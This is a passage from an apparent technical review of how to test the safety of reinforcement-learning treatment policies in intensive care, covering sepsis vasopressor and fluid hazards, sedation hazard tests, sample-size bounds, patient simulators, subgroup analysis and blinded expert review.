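### Four dangerous situations in sepsis

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied this approach to the AI Clinician, a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. Expert clinicians defined four unsafe scenarios, covering too much and too little of each treatment. The researchers then counted how often each scenario arose in 984,269 data points from intensive care records, and how often clinicians made the choice defined as unsafe. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

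| Situation | Unsafe choice | Data points in this situation | Unsafe choices by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL/h of fluid | 29,089 (3%) | 15,630 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressor | 118,869 (12%) | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 (0.07%) | 356 (54%) |
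| Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid already retained | More than 240 mL/h of fluid | 9,409 (1%) | 3,517 (37%) |

Clinicians made 21,489 unsafe choices in total, or 2.2% of all data points. The original AI Clinician made 20,079, and a version retrained for safety made 18,929. The clinicians' counts in the table add up to 22,489, perhaps because some choices met two definitions.

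These totals are almost useless for judging a policy in the rarest scenario, which has only 661 data points. If a policy withheld fluid at all of them, rather than at 356 as clinicians did, its total would rise by only 305, about 1.4% of the clinicians' total. This was also the only scenario in which Festor and colleagues found no significant difference between the original policy and clinicians, but with so few data points, their comparison could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points.

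The researchers counted unsafe choices in the training data, so the policies might do worse with new patients. In some of these scenarios, a policy could also do better than clinicians and still often make unsafe choices. Clinicians left very low blood pressure essentially untreated 54% of the time, so a policy that did so 50% of the time would beat them. A pass criterion should therefore include a maximum rate of unsafe choices as well as a comparison with clinicians.

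### Why a penalty reduces unsafe choices without forbidding them

To make the AI Clinician safer, Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a choice met one of the four definitions of an unsafe choice. They chose 30 by trial and error. Training still maximized expected total reward, so the penalty changed a recommendation only where the unsafe choice's advantage over the best safe one had been smaller than the penalty.

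Suppose the policy predicts a total reward of 80 for leaving a patient's low blood pressure untreated and 40 for giving a low dose of vasopressor. The penalty lowers the 80 to 50, which is still above 40, so the policy still recommends no treatment. The prediction of 80 may be badly wrong, particularly in a rare patient, but the penalty doesn't correct it.

Grouping patients can weaken the penalty further. The original AI Clinician, as Liu and colleagues describe it, sorted patients' conditions into 750 clusters and chose one treatment for each, so a patient with a pressure of 52 would get the same recommendation as everyone else in the cluster. If only 20% of the examples of no treatment in that cluster involve a pressure below 55, the average penalty for no treatment is 6 points rather than 30.

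Retraining reduced the AI Clinician's unsafe choices by 1,150, or about 6%. The new total was 12% lower than the clinicians', the figure that Festor and colleagues emphasise. University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a post by two of the researchers, explains that the safety analysis had identified the lack of a hard-coded rule against obviously dangerous decisions as a potential hazard. The penalty did not add such a rule. A hard limit would have blocked all 18,929 remaining unsafe choices, provided the readings that triggered it were correct.

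Penalties are still useful alongside hard limits. A policy trained with a penalty can learn a safer alternative, whereas a hard limit added after training may leave the clinician with no recommendation. Developers can use the penalty to make unsafe recommendations less frequent and the limit to block the rest.

### When an "unsafe" choice may be right

Some of the clinicians' 21,489 choices were probably correct. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, a sign that their tissues were getting enough blood. The clinicians may have judged that these patients could tolerate the low pressure. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been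 limited at the end of life, but expected that some remained.

Other choices may have been real mistakes. For example, Festor and colleagues suggest that staff may have left very sick patients on high vasopressor doses after their blood pressure had recovered. The records do not separate such mistakes from justified exceptions, so the comparison probably overstates how often clinicians erred.

An exception can justify a clinician's choice without justifying the same recommendation from a policy that lacks the relevant information. Suppose a doctor leaves low blood pressure untreated because the patient is dying and wants only comfort. A policy that recommends no treatment without this information is right by luck, and might recommend the same for a patient who wants full treatment.

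Clinicians could read the notes for a sample of these choices in each scenario. If many had a good reason, the developers can write that reason into the definition, for example by excluding patients with a documented target for high blood pressure. If the policy does not receive that information, it should defer when someone flags such a patient.

### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds to minutes, so a sharp cut in dose can make blood pressure collapse. A sharp increase can cause dangerously high pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a sepsis policy adapted from earlier work would make such changes.

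The policy chose among five dose levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 µg/kg/min. The researchers counted a change of more than 0.75 between consecutive steps as hazardous, which in effect meant going straight from no drug to the highest level or back. The policy recommended at least one such jump for 756 of 2,160 test patients (35%). Clinicians had made such a jump for 60 patients (3%) according to the 2021 paper, or 57 according to the earlier one.

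The researchers then gave the program the change from the previous dose as an extra input and added a training penalty for jumps above 0.75. With the redesigned policy, 170 patients (8%) had a jump, 77.5% fewer than before. Because the researchers made both changes together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

The 2021 paper required sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice" but did not give a number. Jia and colleagues judged that the redesigned policy met this requirement, although nearly three times as many patients had a sudden change under the policy as under clinicians. Another team could reasonably have concluded from the same result that the policy failed.

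The test would also not count a change in dose from 0.04 to 0.786, because the difference, 0.746, is just below the threshold. A policy could therefore reduce its recorded jumps by recommending a tiny dose first and the highest dose at the next step, with little benefit to the patient. The researchers' charts show that the redesigned policy's doses were smoother overall, so this probably does not explain the whole improvement. A second test with a threshold of 0.5 would show how much of the improvement depended on the choice of threshold.

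Redesigning the policy for safety removed about three-quarters of its estimated gain over clinicians. The 2020 paper estimated the value of clinicians' care at 7.16, the first policy at 10.9 and the redesigned policy at 8.07. Festor and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the commonly assumed trade-off between performance and safety was not really apparent in their study, where the policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for clinicians. Both sets of estimates are subject to the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation, so some of the lost advantage may never have existed.

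The redesign was tested on the same 2,160 patients whose cases had revealed the problem, so it may work less well on other patients. Developers should keep some test cases unseen until the end.

Both sepsis studies also replayed recorded care. At each step, the policy received the blood pressure that followed the clinicians' doses rather than its own. If it recommended a high dose at noon and the clinician gave a low one, the 4 p.m. reading reflected the low dose. A replay can therefore reveal a bad recommendation, but it can't show how a patient would respond to a series of the policy's own doses.

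### Hazard tests for sedation

The table illustrates how developers might write five tests for a sedation policy. A unit's own clinicians would have to set the numbers. The tests for oversedation and pain follow American guidelines, which favour light sedation and advise treating pain before adding a sedative. The others reflect known effects of the drugs.

| Hazard | Situation | Recommendation that fails | Pass criterion |
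|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening low blood pressure | Mean arterial pressure below 60 mmHg | A rise in propofol of more than 0.25 mg/kg/h | No failures in 3,000 independent cases |
| Oversedation | RASS of −4 or −5, with no order for deep sedation | A rise in any sedative | No failures in 3,000 independent cases |
| Dangerously slow heart | Heart rate below 50 | Starting or raising dexmedetomidine | No failures in 3,000 independent cases |
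| Untreated pain | Pain of 7 or more out of 10, with stable breathing and blood pressure | More sedative but no more pain relief | Failures in under 1% of cases, with clinicians reviewing each one |
| Drug withdrawal | Seven days or more on an opioid or benzodiazepine | A cut of more than 25% within 24 hours | Failures in under 1% of cases, with clinicians reviewing each one |

A policy that never gave any drug would pass the first three tests, so the last two are needed to catch undertreatment and abrupt withdrawal. The withdrawal test has to add up the recommended dose changes over a day, because small hourly cuts can amount to a large one.

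Romero-Hernández and Camara say that policy B's lower opioid doses for their patient with a comorbidity index of 21 agree with the 2018 American guideline for fragile patients, but one patient is not enough to establish that. The developers could run the pain test on every patient with a high index and check that lower doses had not left them in pain.

Complex patients often meet several of these conditions at once. If the woman is agitated with a mean pressure of 58 and a heart rate of 48, the tests rule out a significant increase in propofol and any dexmedetomidine. That leaves an opioid, a benzodiazepine or no recommendation. Tests that look sensible individually can together push the policy towards a poor third choice, so developers should test combinations of conditions and have clinicians decide which recommendations are acceptable.

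Data cleaning can remove the cases a hazard test needs. Romero-Hernández and Camara deleted the lowest 0.05% of values for each vital sign as implausible. Festor and colleagues' rarest scenario made up 0.07% of their data, so a 0.05% filter could remove many of the most dangerous readings along with the errors. Romero-Hernández and Camara also filled gaps by carrying earlier values forward and estimating the rest with a statistical model. A test for low blood pressure should use measured pressures rather than filled-in ones, and clinicians should check extreme readings before anyone deletes them.

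### How many cases a clean result needs

If a policy makes a harmful recommendation in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that it makes none in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The developers need about 3,000 cases without a failure to bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or about 1 in 630 for the same 3,000 cases.

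The test cases have to come from the hazardous situation itself. In Festor and colleagues' data, low arterial pressure with low central venous pressure occurred at 661 of 984,269 data points. Even if a policy made no errors in those 661 cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 1 in 220. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 cases, which at the same frequency would require about 4.5 million data points.

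The developers would actually need more data, because data points from the same patient resemble one another. If each patient contributes *m* points whose results have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five points per patient and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 3, so the developers would need 9,000 hazardous points, and more than 13 million data points to find them.

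Testing several hazards further increases the number of cases needed for each one. If a team makes five separate claims at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. To be 95% confident in all five together, the team could test each at 99% confidence, which takes about 4,600 clean cases per hazard instead of 3,000.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable depends on how often the situation arises and what happens next. A 20-bed unit with hourly recommendations for each bed would produce about 175,000 a year. If 1% of them came during low blood pressure, and 1 in 1,000 of those were harmful, the unit would get about two harmful recommendations a year. With decision support, a nurse might stop both, but a closed-loop system would carry them out.

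The bound applies only to patients like those in the sample. If 2,900 of the 3,000 cases have healthy hearts, a clean result gives a bound of about 0.1% overall but about 3% for the other 100. Hospitals will rarely have thousands of suitable records for a combination such as heart failure, kidney failure and low blood pressure.

### Finding and making rare cases

Developers can start by pooling records from several hospitals. Liu and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed used versions of a single database from Boston, and they recommend also testing policies on the larger eICU Research Institute database. But hospitals measure different things, and where some of a policy's inputs are missing, as in Lee and colleagues' Salzburg records, a test can't show how the policy would have behaved with all its inputs.

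Targeted sampling makes better use of existing records. A random sample of 3,000 of Festor and colleagues' data points would contain about two from the rarest scenario, whereas a search for the pressures that define that scenario would find all 661. The failure rate among those cases applies only to that scenario, so to estimate the rate across all patients, the developers would have to weight each scenario's rate by how often the scenario occurs.

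Experts can write cases that the records lack. An intensive care doctor could describe a woman who has failing kidneys, new agitation and falling blood pressure after a week of opioids, and state which recommendations would be unacceptable. Written cases can include facts that databases often omit, such as what the patient wants. But doctors can only write about dangers they imagine, and several may imagine the same ones. The 3/n formula does not apply to these cases because they are not a random sample of patients.

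Developers can also alter real records, as in the earlier example of lowering the woman's recorded blood pressure, but changing only one measurement can create an impossible case. A real fall in pressure often comes with a faster heart rate or less urine, and Romero-Hernández and Camara's policies also use earlier measurements and doses. The program might process a sudden drop with no other sign of trouble as a faulty reading. Clinicians should check that altered cases are plausible, or developers may spend time fixing failures that could never happen.

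*Automated search* uses a program to look directly for failures. It starts with a case in which the policy came close to a forbidden recommendation, changes the case slightly and keeps any change that brings the policy closer to failing. It can try thousands of combinations that no expert would write down. A failure in a plausible patient is valuable evidence even if it is extremely rare. Finding no failures does not bound the failure rate, because the search may have missed cases in which the policy fails.

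### Simulated patients

A simulator can show what happens when the policy's own doses determine the patient's next state. Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020), in *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained and tested a policy this way for general anaesthesia. Their simulator calculates how propofol moves between the blood, the brain and other tissues, and then how deeply unconscious the patient becomes:

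unconsciousness = xᵞ / (Cᵞ + xᵞ)

Here *x* is the drug concentration in the brain, *C* is the concentration that produces half the maximum effect, and γ sets how steeply the effect rises. The effect is measured on a scale from 0 (conscious) to 1 (brain death). The researchers varied *C* from 2 to 6. With γ at 5 and a brain concentration of 3, the effect is 0.88 for a patient with a *C* of 2 but only 0.03 for a patient with a *C* of 6.

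The researchers also varied age from 18 to 90, weight from 50 to 100 kg, height, γ, and how fast the drug reaches the brain. Every five seconds, the policy received the measured depth of unconsciousness and adjusted the infusion. They compared it with a standard industrial controller on 1,000 simulated patients. The policy's median error was 1.7%, compared with 3.4% for the controller. It was at least 5% off target 6.0% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the controller.

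The comparison somewhat favours the policy, because the researchers tuned the standard controller for one generic patient but trained the policy on the full range of patients. The policy's errors are more useful for judging safety. They varied little with age and height, but depended on the patient's weight and sensitivity to the drug, particularly *C*. In the worst case, the depth of unconsciousness swung above and below the target. Replaying old records could not have revealed these swings, because they came from the policy reacting to the effects of its own doses.

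Random sampling can still miss the worst combinations. Six characteristics varied independently, so the chance that one simulated patient falls in the least favourable tenth of all six is one in a million. A thousand random patients would almost certainly include none. Automated search suits this problem because the simulator can run any combination of characteristics.

The range of simulated patients should match the purpose of the test. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* describes a test of automated propofol delivery on 1,000 virtual women who were all 36 years old, 70 kg and 170 cm tall, and differed only in how their bodies distributed and cleared the drug. This is a good way to find out how much patients of the same sex, age and size can differ, but it doesn't show how the system would perform in a frail 74-year-old.

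Most of these simulators also leave out what makes intensive care patients difficult to treat. Schamberg and colleagues' model has no blood pressure, pain or breathing, so a policy could perform perfectly while the patient's circulation collapsed. Liu and colleagues describe earlier propofol simulations that did include mean arterial pressure, and note that critical illness can change how patients process and respond to drugs. *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* reports that standard doses often produce the wrong depth of sedation even after planned heart surgery, because patients vary so much.

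A patient's response can also change during treatment. *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models* notes that how a patient distributes and breaks down a drug can change significantly over short periods. Schamberg and colleagues kept each simulated patient's characteristics fixed throughout a run of less than three hours. The woman may stay on a ventilator for a week while her heart and kidneys improve or deteriorate, so a simulator for her would need to vary her response to the drugs during that time.

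More detailed models can represent some of this. *The Impact of Low Cardiac Output on Propofol Pharmacokinetics across Age Groups* studied propofol in 200 virtual subjects when the heart pumps too little blood, using a physiologically based model, which represents the body's organs and the blood flowing between them. Developers could use such a model to test cases like the woman's, but they would have to add pain, agitation, her other drugs and the delays before a nurse responds.

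Testing a policy in a second simulator is less reassuring if the two simulators share equations. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* reports that most patient models for automated anaesthesia come from existing models of drug movement and effect. If those models are wrong about very sick patients, simulators built from them can be wrong in the same way. Developers should first check whether a simulator reproduces what happened to real complex patients after known dose changes. If it can't, a policy's failures in the simulator are still worth investigating, but passing is only weak evidence that the policy is safe.

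### Testing a subgroup

A policy can pass a hazard test overall but fail it for one kind of patient. In the 2022 preprint *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment*, Carey, McInerney and colleagues examined how a recreated version of Jia and colleagues' sepsis policy treated patients who were pregnant or had recently been pregnant. They found 74 such patients and compared them with 370 others of the same sex and similar age. The groups had similar organ failure scores, and about 30% of each died within 90 days.

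Clinicians had given slightly more vasopressor to the comparison group than to the patients with maternal sepsis, and the policy's recommendations differed less between the two groups than the clinicians' choices did. Carey and colleagues took this as a sign that the policy was safe and fair for maternal sepsis, but warned that 74 patients were too few for a strong conclusion. Even if none of the 74 had received a harmful recommendation, the true rate could have been as high as 4%. The 74 were also all the eligible patients in the data, so the policy had probably been trained on most of them.

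The researchers compared how often the policy recommended each dose, but this does not test a hazard. Two groups can receive the same mix of doses even if the high doses go to the wrong patients in one group. Counting sudden dose changes in each group would have tested safety more directly. At the 8% rate that Jia and colleagues reported, about six of the 74 would have had a sudden change.

Carey and colleagues also ranked the policy's inputs by how strongly they affected its recommendations, to see whether it relied on measurements that pregnancy alters. The rankings changed so much across ten retrained versions that they concluded the method was not useful for this purpose. This weakens the evidence from Jia and colleagues, who had used a similar ranking to argue that their policy relied on sensible clinical information.

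They argue that doctors disagree about whether maternal sepsis needs different care, and that pregnant patients should get the same treatment as others until evidence shows otherwise. The argument has some force. Carey and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that British clinicians use vasopressors less in pregnancy, perhaps because they fear harming the baby or because some wards cannot give them. If this leaves women undertreated, a policy that ignores pregnancy could correct an injustice.

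Similar recommendations for pregnant and non-pregnant patients are weak evidence of safety if the policy's inputs don't include pregnancy. Jia and colleagues describe inputs covering demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment, but don't mention pregnancy. Such a policy would treat the two groups alike if they were similar in age and severity. Pregnancy also changes what some measurements mean. A white blood cell count that suggests infection in most patients may be normal in a pregnant one, so giving the same dose for the same reading could be a mistake.

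A better criterion is that every group should meet the same limit on harm, with hazards defined for that group's physiology. Equal doses are a sensible starting point when there is no medical reason for them to differ. When there is a reason, the developers should state beforehand which way the doses should differ and test whether the policy's doses differ that way.

A sedation test could compare the woman with heart failure to a patient of the same age and weight who has the same readings but a healthy heart. Clinicians would generally expect her propofol to be increased more cautiously. Romero-Hernández and Camara's policies do not take diagnoses as input, so they would recommend the same dose for both patients if the patients' recorded measurements and earlier doses matched. The policies would therefore fail a test of whether they account for her heart failure, although they would pass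 a test of equal treatment.

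## Expert review of the recommendations that differ

In an expert review, clinicians judge a sample of the policy's recommendations before it is used for any patient. They can notice dangers in individual cases that no hazard test covers, such as a large dose for a patient who is recovering well. The result depends heavily on which cases they see, what they know about each one, and whether they know which plan came from the policy.

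### Choosing the cases

A test set of 9,400 stays contains too many hours for anyone to read. Developers can start with the largest deviations for each drug, both above and below the clinicians' doses, and add the cases with the fewest similar patients in the records.

Predicted harm is harder to use. Roggeveen and colleagues propose a measure called delta-Q, which is the model's predicted total reward for the policy's action minus its prediction for the doctor's. A large delta-Q means the policy has either found a real opportunity to improve treatment or badly overestimated the reward, and both cases are worth reviewing. But if a policy always picks the action with the highest prediction, its delta-Q can never be negative, so the measure cannot flag a recommendation as harmful. Reviewers need another way to identify harm, such as the hazard limits or a separate model that predicts low blood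 pressure.

The review also needs a random sample, partly because the other criteria will miss some faults. It should include hours when the policy and the clinician agreed, since they may have made the same mistake. A team with time for 120 cases might choose 30 by size, 30 by predicted harm, 30 by rarity and 30 at random. If reviewers found nothing unsafe in the 30 random cases, the true rate could still be about 10%. The other 90 cases can't be used to estimate the overall rate, because the team picked them for looking suspicious.

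### What two patients revealed about a sepsis policy

In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), Ji, Oberst and colleagues reproduced the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy discussed earlier, using 20,090 ICU admissions. Training had produced a model of how patients respond to treatment, which they used to simulate what would happen to patients under the policy's doses. They compared these simulations with the patients' actual notes.

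They picked the first patient from states in which the policy recommended an aggressive treatment that clinicians had chosen at most 1% of the time. She was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Scans had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and her doctors were using diuretics to remove fluid. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid over four hours plus a vasopressor. In that state, clinicians most often gave 30 mL and no vasopressor.

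Only six patients in the training data had received the recommended treatment in that state, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 13 died. If the two treatments were equally good, all six would still survive about 60% of the time, so the policy had in effect based its recommendation on chance.

The second patient came from a state for which the model predicted far better outcomes than patients had actually had. He had pneumonia and advanced lung cancer, and died of respiratory failure. The model had no information about the cancer, and in all five simulations he was alive after 90 days on a policy of restricted fluid and vasopressors, which could not have treated the tumour.

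Ji and colleagues acknowledge that two odd cases prove little, so they checked each suspicion across the whole data set. In the 100 states where clinicians had least often chosen the recommended treatment, there were on average 6.4 examples of that treatment, against 154.5 of the usual choice. Clinicians' usual choice in 99 of those states was no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87. The 100 states made up 26% of the training data.

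The simulations also showed patients leaving intensive care while still on vasopressors, which doctors would hardly ever allow. This happened in 53% of simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, compared with 5% of the recorded ones. One likely cause was that the original study treated stays longer than 80 hours as if they had ended at that point, so the model learned that a critically ill patient might leave at any moment. Another likely cause was that the data were grouped into four-hour blocks, so a patient who stopped the drug early in their last block appeared to leave while on it.

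A high estimated value would not have revealed any of this. But the researchers knew the outcomes and which doses the policy had recommended, so their method is better for finding faults than for judging fairly whether the policy or the clinician was right.

### Where clinicians already disagree

A difference between the policy and one clinician means less if that clinician's colleagues would have disagreed with each other about how to treat the same patient. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, looked for such disagreement in 15,653 ICU stays with low blood pressure. They trained a program to predict clinicians' choices and used it to measure how similar two patients' conditions were. They counted a moment in a patient's stay as a decision point if at least 20 closely similar cases had received one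 treatment and at least 20 had received another.

Grouping these points reduced 102,844 hourly records to 19 "decision regions". In each region, a learned policy chose among no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, and both drugs and fluids together. The researchers trained three policies with different rewards, and the three mostly agreed. Because the policies chose only among common treatments, their effective sample sizes were 705 to 785, well above those of most policies discussed so far. The effective sample size for clinicians' own care was 1,000.

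Clinicians can examine 19 recommendations one by one, and Zhang and colleagues found some more convincing than others:

- In one region, patients had borderline low pressure but otherwise reassuring results. Clinicians tended to give vasopressors, and two of the policies recommended no treatment. The researchers thought this reasonable.
- In two regions, the policies tended to recommend both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received a lot of treatment. In one of them, patients also needed high levels of oxygen, so more fluid might have ended up in their lungs. The researchers wanted to investigate further.
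- In the two regions with the lowest pressures, two of the policies recommended no treatment, while clinicians were split. Zhang and colleagues suggest that no treatment would have helped much. But doctors may also have held back treatment when they expected the pressure to recover unaided, which would make doing nothing look better than it is.

The researchers then read the progress notes of 50 patients whose clinicians had departed from the policy. The notes gave general plans, such as weaning the vasopressor as tolerated, but no reason for any specific action. Reviewers often won't be able to tell why a clinician chose a dose, and shouldn't assume there was no good reason.

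This method is of little use for rare cases, because finding a decision region requires many similar patients who received different treatments. The team has to ask clinicians whether they would disagree about how to treat the woman with heart failure.

### What the reviewers should know

Reviewers should see only what the bedside team knew at the time. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, sent written cases to 191 Dutch doctors and randomly varied the outcome. In a case of abdominal pain, 84% rated the care adequate when they saw no outcome and 88% after a good one, but only 44% after a bad one. Doctors who read the bad outcome also estimated its likelihood at 32%, compared with 15% among those shown no outcome.

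The effect disappeared in a case where the care had been excellent, so it is likely to be strongest when the right treatment is debatable, as it will be for most deviations. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* found a similar bias in 62 supervisors of trainee doctors, who scored the same decisions 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one.

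This bias would favour the policy whenever a patient did badly. The patient received the clinician's dose, so a death makes that dose look wrong and the policy's alternative look better. Complex patients die more often, so reviewers who knew the outcomes would be most lenient towards the policy in the cases where it is least tested.

The case file should include diagnoses, notes and the patient's wishes, even if they were not inputs to the policy. Otherwise the reviewers will lack the same information. It should list measurements and doses with their actual times, because Frost and colleagues found that grouping them into hours often reverses their order.

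Hiding the later record can conceal faults, since Ji and colleagues found several by reading it. The team can collect the verdicts with that record hidden, then open it to look for errors in the data or the model.

### Hiding which plan came from the policy

Some reviewers will distrust an AI's recommendations and others will defer to them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressors for written cases. Seeing an AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 mL an hour compared with seeing no suggestion. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted it by 70 mL an hour, which was not statistically significant.

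These results show that a suggested dose can shift a doctor's own choice towards it, so reviewers should write down what they would give before they see either plan. The results don't show that the AI label itself was more persuasive, because the AI and the other doctors had suggested different doses.

Nagendran and colleagues also found that doctors' attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed its advice, and that their ratings of its explanations did not match how much the explanations influenced them. Asking reviewers to ignore the source of a recommendation, or to report how it affected them, is therefore a poor substitute for hiding the source.

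Both plans should cover the same drugs in the same format and appear in random order. A dose such as 1.37 mg/kg/h of propofol would reveal which plan came from the policy, so the team should round doses to the steps that nurses use. After the reviewers have rated the plans, the team can ask them to guess which was the policy's. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed and the team should interpret the ratings more cautiously.

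### A trial that asks clinicians to spot the machine

*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial whose main outcome is this guess. The trial tests the AI ventilator assistant (AVA), a system for ventilated patients with sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The team designed AVA to advise on more than a dozen components of ventilator care, according to PAIR Center's *Improving Sepsis Care with AI-Based Clinical Decision Support*.

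The researchers planned to recruit 350 doctors and other senior practitioners from six American hospitals. Each participant reads nine cases based on real patients, each with one treatment plan. The plan is randomly chosen to be either AVA's or the one the patient's clinicians carried out. Participants say which source they think it came from and rate whether it is safe and appropriate.

The trial, registered as NCT07025096, began in December 2025 and was due to finish in May 2026. The researchers expected results in 2026, but PAIR Center still lists the project as in progress.

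Under the protocol, a pass would count as a strong early signal of safety and appropriateness, which seems too generous. Suppose one in 20 of AVA's plans is obviously bizarre and the rest are indistinguishable from a clinician's. Participants who spotted the bizarre plans and guessed on everything else would be right about 51% of the time, which is hard to tell from chance. If everyone reads the same nine cases, there is also a 63% chance that none of them has a bizarre plan.

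A system could also fail this test by being better than clinicians in a way they recognise, or pass it by copying their mistakes. The safety ratings will be more useful. If everyone rated the same nine cases, each plan would get about 175 ratings, enough to identify any plan that many clinicians consider dangerous.

### When reviewers disagree

A single reviewer's verdict may depend more on the reviewer than on the plan. *An International Factorial Vignette-Based Survey of Intubation Decisions in Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure* asked 2,294 clinicians whether they would put patients with failing lungs on a ventilator. Within a country, the odds of choosing intubation differed between clinicians by a factor of 2.60 on average, so if one clinician would intubate half of a group of patients, another might intubate 72%. Nurses were less likely than doctors to recommend intubation, and practice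 differed between countries.

A review needs several people from more than one hospital, working independently so that a senior doctor doesn't sway the rest. For sedation, the panel should include nurses, who adjust the drugs hour by hour, and a pharmacist.

The team should then report how far the reviewers agreed. Simple percentages can mislead when unsafe recommendations are rare. Suppose two reviewers each call 10 of 100 plans unsafe, but only five plans are on both lists. They agree on 90 plans, yet on only five of the 15 that either of them considered unsafe. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

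κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

A majority vote would miss some hazards that individual reviewers notice. If each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of noticing a hazard, independently of the others, at least one will notice it 94% of the time, but a majority will only 65% of the time. One "unsafe" verdict should therefore be enough to send a case to adjudication, where the reviewers read one another's anonymized reasons and may change their verdicts. Someone who took no part in the first round then decides. The report should keep the original votes, because a split vote is a different finding from a unanimous one.

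### Turning findings into changes

The right response depends on why a recommendation was wrong.

| Finding | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The policy lacked an important fact | Lung cancer in Ji and colleagues' second patient | Add the fact as an input, or defer when staff flag it |
| Too few patients had received the treatment | The six patients behind the extra fluid and vasopressor | Require a minimum number of patients |
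| Data preparation misled the model | Stays that seemed to end after 80 hours | Correct the records and retrain |
| The recommendation is dangerous whatever the reason for it | More propofol at a mean pressure of 58 | Add a hard limit |
| Reviewers can't tell whether it is better or worse | Fluids and vasopressors for patients who have already had a lot of both | Defer, and propose a study |

Reviewers should then judge the revised policy on new cases. Zhang and colleagues revised their method several times in response to clinicians' comments, and the best policy's estimated gain over current practice rose from 0.15 to 0.37. The comments probably helped, but some of that rise could also have come from revising the method repeatedly on the same records.

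### Judging a new treatment by current practice

Reviewers judge a plan largely by what they and their colleagues would do. This makes them good at spotting bizarre doses, but they may also reject a better treatment because it is not yet in use, or accept a common mistake.

If a policy has learned clinicians' mistakes from the records, reviewers who make the same mistakes might well approve its recommendations. Pain relief is an obvious area where this could happen. Romero-Hernández and Camara cite indications that nearly 70% of intensive care patients have pain that staff miss or undertreat. In the survey by Plaum and colleagues, doctors prescribed fewer opioids for chest pain when the patient's history included a condition such as fibromyalgia or irritable bowel syndrome.

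The objection is serious, but how much it matters depends on whether reviewers can tell harmful departures from merely unfamiliar ones. Suppose that, of 100 departures from usual care, 20 would help patients, 20 would harm them and 60 would make no difference. If reviewers reject 16 of the harmful ones and 10 of the helpful ones, they approve 10 that help and 4 that harm. That is a large improvement, although half the benefit is lost. If they instead reject half of each group because the departures look unfamiliar, they approve 10 that help and 10 that harm, so the review does not separate safe departures from harmful ones.

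A team can test its reviewers by mixing in plans whose merits it already knows. Some should contain a well-established hazard, and others should follow good trial evidence that the reviewers' units have been slow to act on. If reviewers reject both kinds at the same rate, they are reacting to novelty.

It also helps to ask reviewers for physiological reasons. "We never do that" is weak evidence against a dose, whereas others can check a claim like "this will lower her pressure further, and her kidneys need it." But doctors can think of a plausible mechanism for almost any dose, so their reasons are better for identifying dangers than for proving benefits.

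Where there is trial evidence, it should outweigh custom. There is often none for complex patients, and Liu and colleagues note that the great majority of randomised trials in critical care have negative findings. Reviewers will therefore seldom be able to settle a disagreement in the policy's favour by citing a trial.

Reviewers will be unable to either endorse or condemn many of the recommendations that differ from clinicians' decisions. The form should let them answer "uncertain", and ask separately whether they would choose the plan themselves and whether they think it is dangerous. A reviewer may well answer no to both, and a form that offers only "approve" and "reject" would force that reviewer to pick one without recording the doubt.

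An uncertain verdict is a reason to run a small study, since disagreement among informed clinicians helps make a trial ethical. The study can begin without changing anyone's treatment. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022), for example, is a protocol for passively evaluating the sepsis policy in a working hospital.

### One hour in a complex patient's care

Romero-Hernández and Camara judged that policy B's lower opioid doses for their patient with a comorbidity index of 21 were in line with guidelines. But they knew which doses came from the policy, and a blinded panel might reach a more mixed verdict.

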